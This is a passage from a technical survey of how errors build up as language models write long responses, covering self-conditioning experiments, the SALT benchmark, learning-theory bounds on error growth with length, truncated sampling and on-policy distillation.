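In the simplest version, with one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce this, which is too high to match a nearly perfect first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Over long runs, the models made almost no errors when doing only lookups or only additions, so the difficulty lay in keeping track of the total while doing both.

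Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn. Every turn has the same difficulty by design, so this part of the drop comes from the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they increased the share of wrong answers in the history. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when the context contains its own earlier mistakes.

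Increasing model size reduced the harm from length, but not the harm from earlier errors. Larger models completed many more turns without an error, so a larger model is likely to make its first mistake later. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were close to perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but they still became less accurate as the error rate in the history rose.

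Thinking made a much greater difference. Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable however many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a correct result rather than a likely continuation. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each time. The reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected never referred back to earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same effect, as Gemma 3 models still did worse after a history of wrong answers.

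Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words whose values a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could handle no more than about six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula (1 − e)^n, GPT-5's result corresponds to one fatal error in about 9,750 steps. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 ones, but the advantage of reasoning first is far larger than the gaps between the models.

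### Prefix errors and length in the SALT benchmark

Sinha and colleagues used one task and scored a model's answers over separate turns. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, examined long single answers in several tasks. Their benchmark, called SALT, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. A program generates each problem together with its only correct answer, which it divides into units called atoms. The six main tasks are:

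- predicting the output of a Python function
- working out truth values from logical formulas
- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, in which every entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of another
- translating a DNA sequence into its complement by swapping A with T and C with G
- listing all the words of some category, such as colors, in the order in which they appear in a passage

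The problems contain 54,797 atoms in total. Amit and colleagues tested 55 models, ranging from half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy was higher early in an answer than late. When 15% of the preceding atoms were wrong, the next one was correct only about half the time. The link between earlier errors and the next atom's accuracy was weaker in the Python task and stronger for Kronecker products. These are correlations, so differences in prompt difficulty could explain part of them, as in the example above.

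Amit and colleagues therefore also edited prefixes. They used only the DNA task, because changing one letter of the answer doesn't change the correct value of any other letter. For each target position, they replaced some wrong letters in the prefix with the right ones, or some right letters with random wrong ones, and asked the model to write the target letter again. The data include 51,260 trials, 4,910 of them with an unedited prefix for comparison. The table gives the average change in the probability that the next letter is correct.

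| Part of the prefix edited | After corrections | After corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix | +11.7 points | −23.1 points |
| Whole prefix, adjusted for the last ten letters | +8.3 points | −21.4 points |
| Last ten letters | +6.3 points | −23.8 points |
| Last ten letters, adjusted for the whole prefix | +2.5 points | −16.4 points |

Errors in the prefix caused further errors. On average, raising the share of correct letters in the whole prefix by 10 percentage points made the next letter about 4 points more likely to be correct. After adjustment, the share of correct letters in the whole prefix mattered about twice as much as the share among the last ten letters. A mistake can therefore cause errors long after it occurs, and looking only at the text just before an error may miss its cause.

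Inserted errors did two to almost seven times as much harm as corrections did good. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the inserted errors were random, unlike the model's own errors. Amit and colleagues make the same point about their method.

They estimated the effect of length separately, by comparing positions with equally correct prefixes. Accuracy fell early and then leveled off, with 95% of the fall complete after about 67 letters. With a completely correct prefix, the estimated accuracy fell from 92% at the start of the answer to 23% at the longest length. With a completely wrong prefix, it fell from 25% to 2%, so the gap between the two shrank from 67 points to 21. They describe length as a bounded background effect and treat errors in the prefix as the main cause of lost accuracy, but in long answers length did more harm than this description suggests. The length estimate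 is less reliable than the results in the table, because the experiment did not vary length independently.

The 23% figure is close to what random guessing among four letters would give. In the DNA task, the model has to find the next letter by itself in a long string of the same four letters. If it lost its place, it would score about 23% even if it knew the swapping rule perfectly. Losing track in this way would also explain why length did so little harm to the largest models in the running-total task, where the user names the next word at every turn and the model can't lose its place. The 2% figure is far below chance, so the models may have learned from the prefix to write wrong letters. Other explanations could also fit these numbers.

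### Do models correct themselves?

The Qwen3 thinking models stayed accurate after a history of wrong answers, apparently because they ignored their earlier answers rather than correcting them. Ignoring a mistake is harder when it is part of an attempt at the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing a new solution. Most models did worse than when they were given no earlier solution, typically by 10 to 20 percentage points.

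The effect of one wrong draft on accuracy varied greatly between models. On ten questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% and Qwen3-32B from 65% to 41%, while GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. On 21 questions from another competition, GPT-5 dropped from 91% to 85%. These question sets are too small for precise estimates, but the strongest models clearly lost much less accuracy.

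Wrong drafts often lowered accuracy even when the model recognized the error. Most models still did worse when the prompt said that the draft was wrong. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at responses in which the model had correctly rejected the draft, two Nemotron models recovered most or all of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, new solutions were structurally closer to the wrong draft than solutions written without one. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy declined, whereas the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts improved steadily.

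*Pigeonholing* (2026) gives similar results for conversations about multiple-choice science questions. More than 75% of the wrong answers chosen by seven open-weight models had already come up in the conversation. Chance would give about 33% if one of the three wrong options had been mentioned, and more if more than one had. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer in the context, even if it was incorrect.

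Telling a model to check its work has limited value. Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify the running total at every turn. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks added so much text that the models ran out of context earlier. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

A model's confidence doesn't reliably show where the errors are either. For many of the models in SALT, a correct atom received a higher confidence score than a wrong one in the same answer between 45% and 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning raised accuracy but made confidence a worse guide to which parts were right.

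The SALT results also suggest that thinking offers only limited protection. Reasoning models, like ordinary ones, were less accurate after earlier mistakes in the same answer. This is only a correlation, but a plausible reason is that a model usually does its thinking before the first unit of a long answer, while in the running-total task it can think again before every turn. A tester should therefore insert errors where they would occur in practice, whether in earlier turns, in a draft or in the middle of an answer.

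### Applying the results to prose and agents

Most of these experiments use tasks much more uniform than ordinary writing. A hundred nearly identical turns form a strong pattern, which includes wrong answers if many of the answers are wrong. An essay repeats itself much less, so an incorrect date in the second paragraph may have no effect on the grammar or the facts in the tenth. Self-conditioning could therefore be weaker in prose, but it could also be stronger, because a model that has generated a false statement may go on to generate text supporting it, as in the snowballing experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Even within SALT, the link between past and future errors varied by task, so there is no single effect size to apply to essays.

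The results of replacing the prefix are also harder to interpret in prose. A wrong letter in the DNA task leaves the correct next letter unchanged, but a wrong sentence changes what would make a good next sentence. "The city has a famous harbor" is true and follows naturally from "It is Sydney", so a tester would be wrong to count it as an error just because it differs from the continuation of "It is Canberra".

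Kutomanov cites two studies of tasks closer to ordinary writing. In a study of document summaries by Yang and colleagues, the factual accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.75 in the last fifth of a summary and between 0.79 and 0.82 in the earlier parts. The decline is mild, and because the plot shows accuracy by position, length or harder material could explain it rather than earlier errors. In a study of long series of document edits by Laban and colleagues, rare but severe failures accounted for about 80% of the loss in quality, which looks more like occasional collapse than a slow accumulation of small errors.

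Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs by agents, which act on files or websites over many steps. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning, typically because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They note that such judgments are subjective, and without a comparison run nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded with a clean history.

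Giving an agent a clean history is not straightforward. If the agent has entered a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, correcting the transcript leaves the figure in place, so the transcript contradicts the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), whose title states its main finding, also notes that the earlier evidence for self-conditioning comes from edited histories with no environment. A fair test with an agent has to reset the files along with the transcript.

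In prose, a tester can check individual claims. Suppose a model is writing a biography, and the tester replaces the birth year near the beginning with a wrong one from another of the model's attempts, then has the model continue. If the person's age at later events is now wrong too, those errors follow from the false year, much as one wrong total makes the next total wrong. If the model also starts to get unrelated facts wrong, such as the name of a university or the title of a book, the mistake has made it less accurate in general, as self-conditioning predicts.

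## Finding out why error grows with length

Replacing the prefix shows whether a model's own mistakes cause more mistakes, but error can also grow with length for reasons unrelated to the prefix. The model may have learned from too few examples, or it may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of text. More training data reduces only the first kind of error, so anyone trying to improve a model needs to know which kind dominates. Learning theory has fairly precise results on how each kind depends on length, though they concern the text, not its reward score.

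### A distance between distributions of whole responses

Let P be the true distribution of responses to a prompt and Q the model's distribution. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))², summed over all possible responses y.

With many prompts, D² is the average over prompts. D² is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no response in common. Suppose people answer "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10%, and the model gives the same answers 80% and 20% of the time. Then D² = (0.949 − 0.894)² + (0.316 − 0.447)², which is about 0.020, and D is about 0.14.

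D limits how much worse the model's responses can be on average, as measured by any quality score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one. The average score under P can exceed the average under Q by at most ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, and the gap is this large when the score is 1 wherever P is larger and 0 elsewhere. Each term |P − Q| equals |√P − √Q| × (√P + √Q), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ |P − Q| is at most D × √(Σ (√P + √Q)²). The sum under the root is at most 4, so Σ |P − Q| is at most 2D, and the gap in average score is at most D. In the example, the share of "Canberra" answers drops by 0.10, which is within the limit of 0.14.

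If the error per token stays fixed, D² grows with length. Expanding the square gives D² = 2 − 2A, where A = Σ √(P(y)Q(y)) is the overlap of the two distributions. If the tokens are independent, A for the whole response is the product of the per-token overlaps. A squared distance of 0.0001 per token means an overlap of 0.99995 per token, so D² is about 0.10 for 1,000 tokens and 0.79 for 10,000. D² stays the same at every length only if the error per token shrinks as responses get longer.

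### When the model can fit the text

This can happen if the model is able to fit the text. Let Π be the class of models from which training can choose, |Π| the number of models in it, and n the number of complete responses in the training data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that if Π contains the true distribution, the model with the lowest log loss (the usual −log p objective) satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

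D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The length of the responses does not appear. With a million candidate models, 10,000 training responses and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2 × 16.8 / 10,000, or about 0.0034. D is then at most 0.058, so average quality is at most 5.8 points out of 100 below that of the true distribution, whether the responses have 50 tokens or 5,000. (Neural networks form an infinite class, for which similar bounds replace |Π| with another measure of the size of the class.)

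A biased coin shows why total error can stay the same as responses get longer. If a model has to learn only the coin's probability of heads, n training responses of H tokens each give it nH flips to learn from. The squared distance per token is then about 1/(4nH), so the total over a new response of H tokens is about 1/(4n). Longer responses give more chances for error, but they also provide more training data, and the two effects cancel.

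The bound depends on three conditions:

- The class has to contain the true distribution.
- The model has to use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. With separate parameters and a million options at each of 500 positions, log |Π| would be 500 times as large. The bound would rise to about 1.4, which tells us nothing about a quality score between 0 and 1.
- The quality score needs a fixed maximum for the whole response. If every token can earn up to one point, the possible loss grows with the number of tokens.

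When each prompt has exactly one right response, the paper gives a tighter bound of 4D² on the loss of quality, or 1.3 points in the example. Until the model's first mistake, its prefix is identical to the expert's, so the probability of making at least one mistake is the same whether the model writes freely or predicts each token of the expert's text. The proof counts any response with a mistake as a complete loss, so the tokens after the first mistake don't affect the bound. This result is consistent with the quadratic bound from imitation learning, which assumes a fixed error rate per token instead of a fixed number of training responses.

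In the paper's experiments, each imitator had the same network design as the expert it copied, so a perfect fit was possible. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow as episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. But a small GPT-2 that learned from another GPT-2 how to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer strings. According to the paper, this is because longer strings are a harder task that requires a larger class of models, so log |Π| grows with length. The expert networks for longer strings did have larger weights, but this is only an indirect sign of complexity. If the explanation is right, error can grow with length even without misspecification, and more data would reduce it.

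### When the model cannot fit the text

A model may be unable to fit the text because it is too small or because it can't see something the text depends on. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied a robotics version of this problem. They trained simulated walkers, which normally saw only the three most recent observations, to imitate an expert that knew the exact state of the simulation. Their analysis shows that if the simulated world behaves randomly, such an imitator can have an error that no amount of data removes. In their experiments, imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added noise to the motors.

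When no model in the class is perfect, the natural goal is to get close to the best one. Let OPT be the smallest squared distance from the truth that any model in the class achieves. A training method has approximation factor C if the model it returns satisfies

D² ≤ C × OPT + (an error that goes to zero as n grows).

A factor of 1 would mean that, with enough data, training finds a model as good as the best in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a constant factor, independent of length, is possible with unlimited computation. The method that achieves this compares every pair of candidate models on the probabilities of whole responses, which is impractical for a large class. With ordinary log loss, the factor can be of order H, the response length, and can be infinite if a model may assign zero probability to a true token.

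They prove this for the log loss with an example that has only two candidate models. The numbers here are illustrative. Model A is perfect except on one prompt, which makes up 0.01% of the data. After that prompt, it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.1. Model B is perfect except on a different prompt, which makes up 2.3% of the data. After that prompt, it gets the first token wrong one time in five and every later token right. Model A is better because it fails on 0.01% of responses, while model B fails on 0.46%.

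Training minimizes only the log loss. A's average loss is 0.0001 × H × ln 10, because every token of the rare response adds to it. B's average loss is 0.023 × ln(5/4) at any length, because only one token adds to it. For responses of up to 22 tokens, A has the lower loss, so training selects A. From 23 tokens on, training selects B, and the failure rate is 46 times as high. Only the length has changed, and B always recovers at once from its mistakes.

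Replacing the log loss with another loss on individual tokens may not help. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that builds a model one position at a time can have an error of order H times OPT, even when given the exact true distribution. However, their proof uses models with separate parameters for each position, unlike a transformer, and OPT is only 2^(−H) in their worst case. For a 20-token response, OPT is then about one in a million, and 20 times that is still negligible. The theorem therefore shows that the ratio can be large, but not that the error is large enough to notice.

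### A rare prompt that spoils a common one

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example in which the error is noticeable and all prompts and positions share the same parameters. It uses a binary linear model, which writes only the tokens 0 and 1. At each step, a fixed rule turns the prefix into a list of numbers z, and the model gives token 1 the probability σ(θ · z), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula and θ is the list of parameters.

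In the example, θ is a single number between 0 and 1, and there are two prompts (the paper calls them contexts):

- The common prompt has probability 1 − 1/H. The true tokens after it are fair coin flips, and z is 1/√H.
- The rare prompt has probability 1/H. The true response to it consists entirely of ones, and z is 1.

When H = 100 and θ = 0, the model gives every token a probability of 0.5. It is exactly right on the common prompt and fails only on the rare one, which makes up 1% of the data.

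The log loss is nevertheless lowest at θ = 1. After the rare prompt, setting θ = 1 raises the probability of each 1 from 0.5 to 0.73, which reduces the loss by 0.38 per token, or 38 for the whole response. Since the rare prompt has a probability of 1%, this lowers the average loss by 0.38. After the common prompt, the probability of a 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.525. This increases the loss by only 0.00125 per token, which adds about 0.12 to the average loss for the whole response. Every small increase in θ lowers the average loss overall, so training ends at θ = 1, the largest value allowed.

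The model gains almost nothing from this, because its chance of writing 100 ones in a row after the rare prompt is still only about one in 40 trillion. A prompt with probability 1/H can contribute at most 2/H to D², however badly the model handles it. But the prompt's contribution to the log loss adds up over H tokens, which cancels the 1/H. The following table shows the result at different lengths.

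| Length H | D² at θ = 0 | D² at θ = 1 (chosen by training) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.081 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.063 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.00020 | 0.062 | about 310 |

The ratio grows because the best available model improves with length while the trained model hardly does. (The rare prompt also becomes rarer as H increases, so these are three different problems, not one problem at three lengths.)

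An error of 0.06 can greatly affect quality. At H = 10,000, true responses to the common prompt contain 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the trained model's responses contain 5,025 on average. Suppose a response gets a quality score of 1 if it has at most 5,012 ones and 0 otherwise. True responses then score about 0.60 on average, and the trained model's about 0.40.

Exposure bias does not cause this failure. In the example, z depends only on the prompt, so earlier tokens have no effect on later ones. The model would fail in the same way with unlimited data and perfect optimization. A tester who corrected or corrupted the prefix would find no difference, and might wrongly conclude that length does no harm.

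### The best factor for an efficient method

Jiang and colleagues also found a training method for binary linear models that reduces the factor from order H to order √H, or to the number of parameters if that is smaller. The method gives less weight to training responses that have an unusually large effect on the fit. To keep the fit stable, it also adds back the ordinary gradient, multiplied by a small number τ. Let α be the amount of probability that the best model fails to explain. If τ is small, the fit is less stable, which adds an error term of order α/τ. If τ is large, the unusual responses regain their influence, which adds a term of order τHα. The two terms are equal at τ = 1/√H, where each is √H × α, or 100α for H = 10,000.

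They also prove that no efficient method that has to return a model from the class can do better than order √H for models with any number of parameters. The proof assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast randomized algorithm. It relies on errors of about 1/√H per token, which are too small to detect in a few tokens but are clear over a whole response. In the hardest cases, finding a model without such errors would mean solving an NP-hard problem. No one yet knows whether an efficient method could beat √H by returning a model from outside the class, but Rohatgi and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that even such a method could not achieve a constant factor.

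The limit on the loss of quality is D, so multiplying the squared distance D² by C multiplies the limit by √C. The table below assumes H = 1,000, OPT = 0.0001 and unlimited data, and ignores constants that the theorems leave unspecified.

| Approximation factor | D² | Limit on the drop in average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best model in the class) | 0.0001 | 1 point out of 100 |
| √H, about 32 | 0.0032 | 5.6 points |
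| H, or 1,000 | 0.1 | 32 points |

### Whether the choice of distance creates the problem

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) argues that the factor of H comes from using Hellinger distance and is not inherent in next-token prediction. It instead uses the KL divergence between whole responses, which is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over true responses. Minimizing the log loss is the same as minimizing this divergence. The KL divergence of a whole response is also the sum of the divergences at each token, whereas squared Hellinger distances do not add up this way. With KL divergence, the approximation factor can be as close to 1 as desired at any length, but the error from limited data grows in proportion to H, even if all positions share their parameters. Xu and colleagues consider this a good trade because more data can reduce that error.

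The mathematics is correct, but using a different distance doesn't change the text the model writes. In the rare-prompt example, KL divergence falls from 0.69 at θ = 0 to 0.44 at θ = 1, so training selects the best model by this measure. Yet at H = 10,000 that choice lowers the quality score on the common prompt from 0.60 to 0.40. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a rare prompt can dominate it. Hellinger distance is the better guide when responses are judged on a scale with a fixed maximum. KL divergence also limits the loss of quality, to √(KL/2), but here that allows a drop of 0.47.

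### How much of this applies to transformers

Like a linear model, a transformer computes the probability of each token from a weighted sum of features, but it learns those features, while a linear model's are fixed. This may remove much of the problem. In the rare-prompt example, a model with a separate parameter for each prompt could set the common prompt's parameter to 0 and the rare prompt's to 1, which would remove the conflict. A large transformer can similarly learn to treat the two prompts differently. A small one has less capacity to do so, which makes this kind of error more plausible when a small model learns from a large one.

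The lower bounds also describe worst cases. They show that some distributions of text cause a large factor, but not that ordinary text does. OPT may also be too large for the factor to matter. If even the best model has a squared distance of 0.01 per token, then D² for 1,000 independent tokens is 1.99, almost the maximum of 2, so multiplying it by a large factor gives no useful bound. Much of that distance could be harmless variation in wording. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this notion of misspecification suits language model training, and they call for a better one.

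Experiments with trained models also suggest that a growing distance need not mean worse results. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph reasoning task with sequences of different lengths. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to length. They also measured coverage, here the share of true responses to which the model gives less than 1/N of their true probability, so lower is better. This share did not depend on length, and it predicted better than KL divergence whether at least one of N sampled answers would be correct, particularly when N was large. The growth in KL divergence may therefore be unimportant to someone who can sample many answers and check them, but this result is less reassuring for someone who reads only one.

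### Testing for too little data or a poor fit

A tester can measure D with the setup that LeBrun and colleagues used, in which a student model learns from the output of a teacher model with known probabilities P. Averaging over responses sampled from the teacher gives an estimate:

D² = 2 − 2 × average of √(Q(y)/P(y)).

With 100,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.0006 when D² is near 0.01.

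The tester then trains students of the same design on different amounts of data. Suppose D² is 0.012 with 10,000 training responses, 0.007 with 20,000 and 0.0045 with 40,000. These values fit the formula 0.002 + 100/n, where 100/n is the error from limited data and 0.002 is the error that more data won't remove. In real networks, the error from limited data may fall more slowly than 1/n, so using more than three amounts of data is safer.

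Repeating the measurement at several lengths shows which part of the error grows. If it is the part that shrinks as n increases, longer responses just need more data, which is how the paper explains the bracket task. If the floor rises with length, the tester should try a larger student. If the floor disappears when the student has the same design as the teacher, misspecification caused it.

If the floor remains even then, the optimizer is probably the cause, since a perfect fit exists and training failed to find it. Chen and colleagues prove for linear models that plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples, can make coverage worse as sequences get longer. Rescaling the gradients removes this dependence on length.

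A small student can have a floor in D² either because no student of that size can do better or because training on log loss produced a worse student than that size allows. To find out which, the tester can train the same student again with less weight on the rare prompts that have the highest loss, then measure D² on the original mix of prompts. If D² falls, a better student of the same size exists, and ordinary training didn't produce it because it was fitting the rare prompts.

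## Reducing error growth in training and during generation

Developers can make bad tokens rarer, train a model to continue well after its own mistakes, or have it rewrite mistakes before it finishes the response. In the two-state model, making bad tokens rarer lowers ε, while training the model to continue well after mistakes can also raise r. These methods aim to improve the text, but they don't make a reward model's score more reliable.

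### Cutting off improbable tokens

A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, and at most steps nearly all of them would be wrong. Each has a tiny probability, but together they matter in a long response. Suppose this tail of bad tokens has a total probability of 0.1% at every step. The chance of drawing at least one of them in 500 tokens is

1 − 0.999^500 = 39%.

With a tail of 1%, the chance is 99%.

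Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, attribute part of the tail of the model's distribution to the training objective. The −log p loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to text that occurs in the data. Training therefore spreads probability widely enough to cover every sample, including flawed ones, and the model ends up giving too much probability to corrupted text that nobody would write.

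Truncated sampling sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero and rescales the rest before drawing a token. Top-k and top-p, described earlier, are two such rules. A newer one, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.05, the cutoff is 0.04 when the top token has a probability of 0.8, and 0.005 when it has a probability of 0.1, so min-p keeps more tokens when the probabilities are spread out. These rules require no retraining and add almost no computation.

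Whether truncation helps depends mostly on the temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 1.3 makes a token with probability 0.00001 about 14 times as likely relative to a near-certain one. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 fairly small open-weight models on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by 17 to 38 percentage points in six of the models and by at most 10 in the other seven. In those six models, the share of responses that hit the length limit or gave no answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share with a wrong answer did not rise. The lost accuracy therefore seems to come from responses that go wrong and never recover, rather than from a series of small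 mistakes.

At a temperature of 1.3, every truncation rule La Rosa tried on the fragile models improved their accuracy. The best rule for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On models that held their accuracy, no rule clearly helped at 0.7 or 1.0, and most default temperatures are between 0.6 and 1.0. Each task had only 50 questions, so a gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

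A developer can detect this failure without knowing the right answers. If more responses reach the length limit or end without an answer as the temperature rises, the sampler is choosing too many low-probability tokens. Reading a few of these responses is a useful check, because a long but sensible response can also reach the limit.

Cutting too many unlikely tokens removes good ones as well. Suppose the next word should be "Molonglo", the river on which Canberra lies, and the model gives it a probability of 4%, behind better-known names that total 92%. Top-p at 0.9 removes it, so the chance of the right answer falls from 4% to zero, and drawing more samples can't help. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often these rules exclude words that people chose. Across five open models, top-p at 0.9 made about 8% of the tokens in human-written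 text unreachable, and top-k with k = 10 about 18%, or about 40 and 90 tokens in a 500-token passage. Content words were affected most. Rules that keep every token above a probability floor excluded about 4% to 5% at their most permissive settings. Signs of cutting too many tokens are bland wording and repeated samples that all miss the same rare answer.

The choice of sampling rule matters less than the number of published rules suggests. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) compares min-p and top-p on 200 school mathematics problems, keeping the two texts identical for as long as the rules allow. The texts had diverged in 73% of the pairs within 256 tokens, and in about 94% within 1,024. Yet across the eight pairs of rules compared for accuracy, the largest gap was about 2.4 points. Most of the tokens on which such rules differ seem to change the text without changing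 how often the answer is right.

### Training on the model's own prefixes

Truncation does not help a model continue well after it has made a mistake. Training has to include prefixes that contain mistakes to improve this.

Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, was an early attempt to reduce error growth. During training, the software replaces some of the true preceding tokens with the model's own choices, increasingly often as training goes on. But the target is still the next token of the original document, which may not fit the altered text. In "It is Canberra, a planned city", the software might replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" and still train the model to continue with "a planned city", so the model practices continuing from a mistake but learns to follow it with another false statement.

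DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), from the paper by Ross and colleagues that gave the bound uTε, avoids this by consulting the expert again. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the trainer adds these answers to the data, retrains, and repeats the cycle. After "It is Sydney", an expert might continue with "or rather, Canberra", which gives the training data an example of recovering from a mistake. But a person would have to supply a next word for every prefix the model writes, which is far too expensive for long texts.

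On-policy distillation replaces the person with a stronger language model, called the teacher. *Pass the Baton* (2026) describes it as standard in the later stages of training. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a blog post from an AI company, gives the procedure:

1. The model in training, called the student, writes a response.
2. The teacher processes the response in one pass and computes its own probability for each token after the student's prefix.
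3. Each token gets a reward of log p_teacher − log p_student.
4. An update makes tokens with a positive reward more probable and tokens with a negative reward less probable, and the student writes new responses.

Suppose the student gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.15 after "It is", and the teacher gives it 0.01. If the student writes "Sydney", the reward is log(0.01/0.15), or −2.7, so training makes the mistake rarer. Suppose the student then continues from "It is Sydney" with "or", the start of "or rather, Canberra". The student gave "or" a probability of 0.02 and the teacher gives it 0.3, so its reward is +2.7 and training makes the correction more common. Training on the teacher's own responses would rarely include this correction, because the teacher hardly ever writes "Sydney" there.

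On-policy distillation takes little compute if a good teacher already exists. Thinking Machines Lab cites the Qwen team's results for a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on teacher-written responses. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while adding on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. The student gets no reward for tokens it never writes, so developers usually train it on teacher-written responses first.

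The teacher's corrections are less reliable after a bad prefix. Thinking Machines Lab shows a response in which the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave a low probability to the phrases that led to the error, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), the teacher's probabilities at such points are split between continuing the error and correcting it. If the student keeps repeating one phrase, the teacher also gives further repetition a high probability and no longer corrects the student.

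*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how common this is by having the teacher complete prefixes of the student's responses. When the student's full response was correct, the teacher reached the right answer from prefixes of that response at least 93% of the time. Incorrect responses made up 61% of the training tokens, and 53% of those tokens came after prefixes from which the teacher succeeded less than a fifth of the time. That is about a third of all training tokens (0.61 × 0.53). Some of the problems were too hard for the teacher from the start, so wrong prefixes explain only part of its failures.

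Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained students only on mathematics problems that the student got wrong at least a quarter of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the students' probabilities kept getting closer to the teacher's. The size of the decline is uncertain. Three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20 and 0 points on a test of 30 problems, and the untrained student scored from 40% to 46.7% on repeated tests. The same software raised a weaker model's score on GSM8K from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a software fault does not explain the decline.

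The main warning sign is that the student gets closer to the teacher while its accuracy stays flat or falls. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) lists others, including responses that get longer, contain repeated self-corrections or never end. A sensible precaution, from *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), is to train on the whole response if the student succeeds and only on an early part of it if the student fails.

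Distillation can also be done with less compute. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* finds that sampling the student's responses once, before training, can give better accuracy than resampling them throughout training. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) avoids sampling from the student by training on a mix of the actual next tokens and the teacher's full probabilities. This may make mistakes rarer, but it doesn't directly train the student to recover from them.

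Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the finished response, not a teacher. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. In one attempt it writes a wrong intermediate result, corrects it and reaches the right answer, while the attempts with uncorrected errors fail. The update makes both the correction and the original error more probable. The method can separate useful tokens from harmful ones only by averaging over many attempts, which is one reason it takes so much computation.

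If the model solves a problem only 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time. No attempt then scores above average, so the model learns nothing from them. A large share of problems with no successes is a sign that the problems are too hard. If the score comes from a reward model, it can be wrong, so the developer also needs a safeguard such as a KL penalty or support-based training.

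### Revising text already written

In ordinary generation, a token never changes once the model has written it, so a correction has to come later in the text. Models often fail to write one. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether they lack the knowledge or fail to use it. Each test used the same error twice, once in the user's message and once in the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

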